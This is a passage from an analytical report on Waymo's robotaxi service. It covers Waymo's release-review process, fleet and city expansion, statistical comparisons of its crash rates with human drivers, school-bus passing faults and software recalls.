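| Predicted collisions | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff must retrieve |
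| Rules of the road | How well the cars obey traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity | Each software bug, judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for closing them |
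| Field safety | Problems in cars already in service, which can lead Waymo to suspend them |

Each of the twelve criteria has an owner who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior managers weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board relies on judgement rather than a formula to combine the results, although Favarò and colleagues write that a single event has been enough to block a deployment in the past.

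The board also decides how a release goes out. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. The division matters because the same rules can carry different risks in different cities. For instance, Waymo may have approved its cars for a given intensity of rain that falls far more often in one city than another.

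A mileage cap limits the harm from anything the review has missed. If a problem in a new city would cause one serious crash every two million miles, 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 400 days on average to have that crash. That gives Waymo a long time to detect milder incidents from the same problem first. A thousand cars would take only 20 days. This helps explain why Waymo opens new cities with dozens of cars.

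After mapping and supervised tests in a new city, Waymo offers driverless rides first to employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to everyone. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, tens of thousands of people had joined the waiting list, and Waymo let them in gradually (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Service areas usually start at 20 to 60 square miles and then grow.

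Waymo's method is more open than anything Cruise published before its crash, and parts of it address what went wrong at Cruise. For example, Waymo treats stalled cars as a safety problem and sets a target for them, whereas Cruise's chief executive dismissed complaints about stalled cars as being about traffic delays. But Waymo has not published the thresholds for most of its criteria, so outsiders can't check whether a city passed comfortably or barely. Everyone involved in the decision, including the reviewers who check the safety case for bias, works for Waymo.

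Freeways are a test of how well the reviews predict trouble. Favarò and colleagues say they need an extra check of whether staff can support the service. Waymo opened freeways to riders in November 2025, and its own monitoring led it to halt freeway rides from May to July 2026. It halted them again that November, after the California DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways on the 11th. Besides the work-zone incidents, one car had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had judged its cars ready for freeways twice in a year, and the DMV disagreed within four months of the second decision.

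### From the fifth generation to the sixth

The minivans Waymo used when it opened its Phoenix service ran the fourth version of its driving system. The Jaguars use the fifth, which Waymo introduced to riders in San Francisco. Waymo announced the sixth version in 2024 and built it to cost less.

| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle | Jaguar I-Pace | Ojai, a van from the Chinese maker Zeekr |
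| Public rides since | 2021 | August 2026 |
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |

Waymo says that it can use fewer than half as many cameras because each one is better, and that the sensors still overlap enough to compensate if one fails. It designed the sixth generation for harsher winter weather, which would let it operate in cities it has so far avoided. The Ojai is roomier than the Jaguar and has sliding doors.

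Outside estimates put the cost of a finished Jaguar at about $100,000 to $150,000, so a cheaper vehicle matters a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes the Ojai van as a move towards a larger and profitable fleet. Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 19 August, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. It can't have saved much yet, because only about 300 of its nearly 4,000 vehicles were Ojais at the time. Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego were next.

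Waymo also needs the van because it is running out of Jaguars. It ended up buying about 3,500, and the last are entering service this year. Hyundai's deliveries are not due to start until 2028, and Waymo announced a Toyota model only in October. The reported plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 therefore depends largely on how fast Zeekr can build Ojais and Waymo can fit them out.

Waymo's software has changed as much as its hardware. Earlier versions used separate programs for detection, prediction and planning. In December 2025 Waymo described a system built around one large learned model, trained on driving data and adapted to several tasks. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, notes that the model has a fast part and a slow part, and that Waymo published the description after its cars had killed pets.

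The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data for split-second decisions. The slow part uses Google's Gemini models, which handle language and images, to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning car at the roadside. The system uses both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, which a separate check examines before the car follows it. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses it to train smaller ones. Waymo also uses versions of the same model to run its simulator and search its driving for mistakes.

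Waymo argues that a system trained this way carries over from one city to another, so engineers mostly need to confirm local differences. Its record partly supports this. In November 2025 Waymo announced that it was starting work in Tampa, and in September 2026, less than ten months later, it opened driverless rides to the public there. The same process had taken years in San Francisco.

Some of that speed would have come anyway, as Waymo gained experience, staff and money. Most of the ten new cities are also relatively easy places to drive, because they are in Florida, Texas or the desert Southwest, where streets are wide and snow is rare. Denver, which opened to a waiting list in September, is in its first winter with passengers. New Orleans and Minneapolis, where Waymo began work at the same time as in Tampa, still had no public service in late November.

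### The service in December 2026

Waymo runs about 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. The count of 15 matches Potter's and includes Denver and Las Vegas, which have waiting lists. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, counted 14 cities on 1 September, two weeks before Waymo added Las Vegas. Excluding Denver and Las Vegas gives 13, the total some reports still used in November.

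Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg has estimated it. The table lists the ten largest estimates, as reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), with the size of each service area after the October expansions.

| Metropolitan area | Open to everyone since | Estimated cars, September 2026 | Square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | June 2024 | Over 1,200 | 348 |
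| Los Angeles | November 2024 | Over 900 | 213 |
| Phoenix | October 2020 | Over 500 | 353 |
| Austin (through Uber) | March 2025 | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta (through Uber) | June 2025 | Over 200 | 112 |
| Miami | April 2026 | Over 200 | 151 |
| Nashville | June 2026 | Over 100 | 79 |
| Dallas | August 2026 | 100 | 47 |
| Orlando | April 2026 | Over 50 | 118 |
| Houston | August 2026 | Over 50 | 50 |

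The five areas that Waymo had opened by mid-2025 hold at least three quarters of its fleet, so most of the new cities are still small operations. San Antonio and Denver had only dozens of cars each. The 15 areas cover about 1,900 square miles and 11 million residents, up from 218 square miles and 1.65 million people in early 2024. Waymo added nearly 250 of those square miles in a single week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Riders can also reach six airports, though three are open only to riders admitted from a waiting list.

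California accounts for about 70% of Waymo's half a million weekly rides. The state's figures are the most reliable measure of demand because companies must report their trips to the California Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard found 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The monthly total was the highest so far and 50% more than a year earlier.

July and August were weaker, averaging only about 288,000 rides a week, and the quarter's total of 4.08 million was 3% lower than in the previous three months. Waymo's freeway pause lasted until the end of July, and access came back gradually after that. September's weekly figure was only 8% above the April peak, so growth in California has slowed a great deal since the spring. If the present freeway ban cut rides to the level of July and August, Waymo would lose about a fifth of its California business, although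 more cars and a larger service area should reduce the drop. Its cars were empty for nearly half the miles they drove in the state that quarter.

In August 2026, the CPUC also expanded the area in California where Waymo may carry passengers, adding Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. The approval covers 18 counties; Waymo had previously reported on five. Hubbard cautions that the approval does not show where Waymo actually carries passengers.

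Waymo's launch in San Diego depended on a permit. The DMV cleared the area in November 2025, and the local transit board passed a resolution against Waymo two months later. The CPUC's decision was the last one Waymo needed, according to Aere (2026) in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, and public rides began less than three weeks later, on 1 September. Sacramento still has no public service.

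### Plans abroad

Waymo plans to open in six cities outside the United States: Tokyo and Madrid in 2027, Munich late that year, Toronto and Singapore in 2028, and London with no firm date. It has also set up subsidiaries in France, the Netherlands and Switzerland but has not announced a service there.

Waymo begins its work abroad the same way as at home. In August it said it would spend the following weeks mapping Munich's streets and testing with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). But these cities will be a much harder test than Tampa of the claim that the system carries over from one city to another. Traffic keeps left in London, Tokyo and Singapore, the signs and road markings differ in all six, and Waymo will need approval from regulators who have never dealt with it before.

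## Whether Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers

Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets in the five areas where Waymo has operated longest. Nobody has yet shown the same for fatal crashes, because they are so rare that even Waymo has not driven enough miles to measure a difference.

### How many miles a fleet needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were safe. They started from the American road death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

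Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Its chance of a death in any one mile, r, is 1.09 in 100 million, so its chance of completing that mile without a death is 1 − r. Its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is this small. A clean record is convincing only if such a fleet would rarely achieve it by luck. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, "rarely" means 5% of the time:

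- e^(−rn) = 0.05
- rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
- n ≈ 3 ÷ r ≈ 275 million miles

For any rare event, dividing 3 by the rate gives the event-free mileage needed. Human drivers injure people about 70 times as often as they kill them, so a fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to pass the same test.

These distances are the minimum a fleet with a perfect record must drive to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Measuring a fleet's death rate, or showing that it is 20% better, takes far more driving.

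| What the fleet must show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

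Waymo had counted 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, 220.6 million by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June, so the total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter. These miles come only from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At this pace Waymo would have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but would need about another 50 years to reach 11 billion.

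### Three fatal crashes

Waymo passed RAND's minimum distance, but its cars had been in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, and the authorities did not consider the Waymo at fault in any of them, according to Westword.

| When | Where | What happened | The Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | San Francisco | A speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light and killed a passenger in one of them | Empty and stationary when another vehicle hit it from behind |
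| September 2025 | Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo. A second driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled | Empty, travelling at 8 mph and slowing for a pedestrian before a right turn |
| Reported August 2026 | Dallas | Another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the Waymo's path | Empty, travelling at about 24 mph and slowing before it hit the pedestrian |

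Shaban reported for a local television station that the San Francisco crash was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. NBC Bay Area reported seven people injured. The account of the Tempe crash comes from Boing Boing (2025) and from Waymo's own report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Police blamed nobody for the Dallas crash, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). A Cruise car faced much the same situation in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian in front of it.

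RAND's death rate is an imperfect standard for judging these three crashes because it divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, and one crash often involves several vehicles. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's record counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the human figure must also count each vehicle in a crash.

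Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that human drivers in Waymo's first four areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice RAND's rate, so a record with no fatal crashes would have to last only about 136 million miles.

At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two by the end of June, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened later and outside the five areas. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer by luck about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 20% more.

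A 2020 paper, *Automated Driving System Safety*, proposed using exact calculations of this kind for fleets with ten or fewer fatal crashes. According to the paper, RAND and others had relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for such small numbers. With two fatal crashes, a fleet needs about 286 million miles to show at 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. With three it needs about 350 million, and each further fatal crash adds more than 60 million. Counting the Dallas crash, Waymo had had three. It should have reached 350 million miles in about November 2026, but a fourth fatal crash would have raised the threshold again.

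Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths and says it hasn't driven enough miles to make one. It points instead to a study in which its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason for optimism, since many fatal crashes involve drunk driving or speeding, which the software avoids. But the simulation covers only crashes that humans have already had, so it can't reveal a new kind of failure, such as a software fault that appears in every car at once.

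### The evidence on injuries

Injury crashes are common enough to measure, and researchers have compared Waymo with human drivers in four main ways. The percentages in the table show how far Waymo's rate per mile was below the human benchmark.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's peer-reviewed paper, 2025 | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
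| | | | Serious injury or death | 85% | About 40–99% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers in the same areas | Property-damage claims | 88% | About 78–95% |
| | | | Injury claims | 92% | About 72–99% |
| Waymo's data to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| | | | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 77–86% |
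| | | | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, unadjusted | Any crash worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| | | | Nonfatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

Swiss Re, which insures insurers, found nine property-damage claims against Waymo, where it would have expected 78 from human drivers, and two injury claims, where it would have expected 26. The intervals for Swiss Re and Waymo's latest data were calculated from the number of claims or crashes.

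Waymo's 2025 paper and its regular data releases use the same method. Waymo counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and divides that number by its driverless miles. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. It leaves out freeways and vehicles such as lorries, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes.

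By that method, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo had about 183. Nearly half of the difference comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark is 404 injury crashes and Waymo had 15. Waymo also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The smallest reduction, 48%, was in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

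Serious-injury crashes are a weaker basis for conclusions because Waymo has had so few. The 85% reduction from the 2025 paper, which eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* repeated, is probably based on about two crashes. The 2026 figure is based on three, two of which appear to be the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. Still, human drivers would have had about 58, so three is very few.

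The study by Teoh and colleagues is the most independent of the four. Its three authors did the work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They read the written account of each crash reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes, involving several companies, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

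The IIHS study also has weaknesses. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is a matter of judgement, and the paper had not passed peer review when IIHS released it. Its data, which cover 50 million miles, end in 2024. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage figures, and Waymo's website quotes an IIHS officer under the heading of research partners. But they did the coding themselves and counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

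### Whether the human benchmark is fair

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. It concedes that a national estimate may not suit each city. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

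Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. In Phoenix the two estimates are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole gap. In San Francisco that correction explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive.

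Waymo's choice is reasonable, because a taxi fleet works mostly in busy districts, but it greatly affects the result. Comparing all the injury crashes in Waymo's latest data with the IIHS figures for human drivers removes both adjustments. Waymo's rate is then 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because only its count includes injuries that police never recorded.

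In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes of all severities was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the difference may reflect inconsistent reporting to police, and the figures support this. Injury crashes make up more than half of the human crashes in San Francisco's police records but under a third in Phoenix's, so San Francisco's records are probably missing many minor human crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers'. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but it had only two crashes there.

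Time of day is harder to adjust for. Late-night driving is more dangerous, and robotaxis do a lot of it. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. Waymo says it can't adjust for this because human mileage figures are annual averages. The omission probably makes Waymo look less safe than it is. Weather may have the opposite effect, since Waymo can take its cars off the road in a storm while many people keep driving.

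Some critics think comparing Waymo with the average human driver sets the bar too low. Streetsblog USA made that argument about the IIHS study, and Teoh and colleagues partly agree, writing that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers and that beating it does not by itself make a driverless car safe. Kalra and Paddock put the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol impairment at 41%. If drunk drivers accounted for the same share of injury crashes, which is probably too high, removing them from the human average would lower Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 70%.

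Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the safety of the roads as they are, drunk drivers included. It also compares its software with an alert, sober driver in simulation, but it can't calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Swiss Re partly answers a related complaint, that Waymo's new cars have an unfair advantage over old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

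### Empty cars, new software and blame

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. Of the 33 occupied Waymo cars, 15 were in crashes with an actual or possible injury, compared with six of the 31 empty ones. If every car had been occupied and had the same injury rate as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. That would shrink an 82% reduction to about 75%. If this adjustment were added to the sceptic's harsh comparison, Waymo's injury rate would still be lower than human drivers' in all four cities, by about a quarter in San Francisco and by more elsewhere.

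Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless cars with human drivers on how often a crash hurts someone, and estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

Waymo responds that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. The airbag data is Waymo's strongest evidence because it avoids the problem of empty cars, needs no correction for unreported crashes, and depends less on location, since the human benchmark for San Francisco is only about 1.5 times the one for Phoenix. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark. They are therefore very likely to be in at least 70% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets Waymo has studied.

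That result is an average over many software versions and five areas. Waymo leaves a new area out until its cars have driven enough there for a comparison, so the figures do not yet cover the ten areas it entered in 2026. They also exclude freeways. A bad start in one city would barely change the average. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers over their first two million miles in a new area, adding those miles would lower the overall reduction by only about half a percentage point.

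Waymo responds that pooling versions is normal in research on car safety, and that recent driving dominates the total. More than a third of the 271.3 million miles date from the first half of 2026. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer serious ones over 220 million miles, and the figures in the next release were almost the same. The extra 50 million miles seem to have added no serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about eight. This is good evidence that the cars' safety has not declined overall, but it doesn't rule out a fault limited to particular places or situations.

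Waymo's cars can also look safer than the evidence supports in areas where they have driven few miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about one time in seven.

Waymo employees wrote the company's papers and helped write the Swiss Re studies. Waymo points to peer review and to the crash lists and mileage tables that anyone can download and check. The mileage is the hardest part to verify, but a rough check is possible in California. The state data that Hubbard used to count remote assistance imply that Waymo drove about 33 million miles there between July and September 2026. Waymo's own figures for the previous quarter are about 31 million.

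The crash rates include crashes regardless of who was to blame. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, which often works against it. In July 2026, for example, a driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report, which lists the crash as involving a serious injury.

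Other evidence suggests that Waymo's cars seldom cause the crashes they are in. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or possibly was, the main contributor in ten of the 64 driverless crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Insurance claims measure responsibility more directly because they concern what one party may owe another. Waymo cites Swiss Re's results when people ask about fault.

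But counting only collisions can also hide harm. To match police records, Waymo's comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, for instance by making another driver swerve. Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that happen not to cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

An earlier study, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), was less favourable to driverless cars. According to Jang's summary, it compared 2,100 crashes of automated cars with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated cars did better in most conditions, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning. The study is weak evidence about Waymo because its sample mixed driverless cars with supervised ones and with ordinary cars using driver assistance. Jang looked only at driverless cars and found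 that the share of their crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share for human drivers.

### What NHTSA's crash reports leave out

Every comparison except Swiss Re's depends on the reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. NHTSA designed these reports to find defects, and they have several faults when used to measure crash rates.

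The most serious problem is that companies do not have to report their mileage, and a count of crashes means little without it. For instance, Westword put Waymo's total at more than 1,600 collisions since 2020, which is less alarming when divided by the miles driven. Many of these collisions are also trivial. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

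Researchers must also clean the data extensively. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 incidents, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. They then discarded about a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, happened with a person driving, or were not really crashes. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, which will reduce trivial reports but makes it harder to compare years.

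Jang identified two ways to misread the forms that companies fill in. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for cars with no operator finds almost only Waymo's. Towing is also a poor sign of a bad crash. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, because companies collect a driverless car that can't continue on its own even when the damage is slight.

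The injury labels are unreliable too. In May 2024 a speeding car hit a supervised Waymo on a Los Angeles freeway. The report to NHTSA lists the worst injury as serious, but the highway patrol described the injuries as mild to moderate, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. The companies write the crash accounts themselves, often with passages blacked out. Jang found 512 crashes in which the form named a police agency, but in 46% of them the written account gave no sign of a crash worth reporting to police.

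IIHS wants NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location, mark one main record for each crash and use the police injury scale. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Cruise and Zoox

Neither Cruise nor Zoox has published the mileage needed for the same comparison, but a rough estimate is possible for Cruise. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a reasonable person might have reported to police, nearly all of them in 2023. Cruise said it had driven more than five million miles by October of that year. Five million miles would mean about eight such crashes per million miles, compared with 2.4 for human drivers in San Francisco and 1.56 for Waymo there.

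The estimate probably exaggerates the difference from human drivers, because most of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, where police seem to record few minor human crashes, and its cars often worked at night. But those reasons also apply to Waymo, and Cruise's rate was still about five times Waymo's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, also found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco, though they had only about 750,000 Cruise miles and a million Waymo miles. Both results fit the complaints of former Cruise employees that its software was not ready.

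There is even less evidence for Zoox. Ten of its crashes between 2021 and 2024 met the IIHS standard, but none happened in driverless operation, so they are little evidence of how its robotaxis drive on their own. Zoox's fleet is too small to measure its risk of fatal crashes, but measuring its risk of injury crashes takes fewer miles. By RAND's formula, Zoox would need to drive only about two million miles without an injury crash to show that its rate is below the human rate in the IIHS study, and its fleet could cover that distance in a year. Outsiders could then judge its record if Zoox published its mileage.

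## Faults that appeared as Waymo's fleet grew

Waymo's cars passed their first million miles without a safety driver in early 2023. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would have appeared about once by then. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so the same fault would appear about 50 times a quarter, even if the cars were no worse.

Road testing before a release seldom catches faults this rare. A 100,000-mile test would miss a once-in-a-million-miles fault nine times in ten, and even a million-mile test would miss it more than one time in three. Each new software version can also add faults, and miles driven on the old version provide no evidence about those.

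NHTSA used similar reasoning in October 2025, when it opened an inquiry with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. The agency was acting on a single media report from Atlanta, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it concluded that there had probably been other similar incidents.

### Why the cars passed school buses

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It crossed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, then turned left and drove past the extended stop arm on the bus's other side.

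Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software has a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

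Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations that this fault had caused, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the cars covered about 18 million miles from mid-September until the last of them had new software, or one citation every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have taken five months to receive one. Illegal passes were more frequent than citations, because a pass leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

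Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to the Austin school district. According to the district's lawyer, Waymo assured the district in the letter that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The lawyer's reply, quoted in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, listed 19 illegal passes in Austin, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road.

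Those five passes are weak evidence that the update failed, since some of the cars may not have received it yet. But they show that Waymo gave its assurance too early, because the update had only begun to go out that day.

Schools in Atlanta recorded six more passes, bringing the total in the two cities to 25, about twice the number of citations that Waymo traced to the fault. Some of the other passes may not have led to a citation, and some may have had causes that the update did not address.

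### The remote assistant's mistake

The pass on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. A remote assistant told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus did not have its signals on. In the NTSB's account, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has five lanes and no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it, and a fourth passed in the lane next to the Waymo. When the assistant answered "No" to the question about the signals, the Waymo drove on, and a car behind it also passed the bus.

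Five human drivers broke the law at the same stop, four of them before the Waymo did. That supports Waymo's view that people set a low standard around school buses. But the Waymo had at first obeyed the law, and would have continued to if it had not asked for help.

Asking a person improves safety only when that person is more likely to be right than the software. A car that wrongly passes a school bus may hit a child, while one that waits unnecessarily loses a few seconds. A safer rule would let an assistant tell the car to keep waiting, but would require more than a single "No" from the assistant before the car passes a bus that might be loading. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer or what the assistant could see.

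As the fleet grows, the remote staff who help stopped cars also make more mistakes. They helped stopped Waymo cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026. If they were wrong once in 10,000 times, they would have made about 16 mistakes, though most would probably have been harmless.

### Whether the fix has held

Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the update. Besides the 12 January case, the NTSB lists one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It also added a 25 March case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

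On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query covering 2,895 cars. A recall query examines whether a company's remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. The blog Bot Mutiny (2026), which examined the agency's filing, notes that the total number of incidents is hidden.

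*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has not had a school-bus citation since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, but Waymo's cars drove roughly 80 million miles in the school weeks between April and early November. At the autumn 2025 rate, they would have received about 50 citations over that distance. If Waymo's statement is right, the problem has become much rarer. The November 2025 update was not enough on its own, since the passes continued into March, and Waymo has not explained publicly which later change reduced them.

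The NTSB's investigation is still open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the earliest.

### Eight recalls

Waymo has filed at least eight software recalls since 2024. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as the sixth, and two more followed in November.

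| Filed | Cars | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction of how a towed pickup would move | New software |
| June 2024 | 672 | Failure to avoid a utility pole in an alley | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | New software, in place since 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses | New software, now under review by NHTSA |
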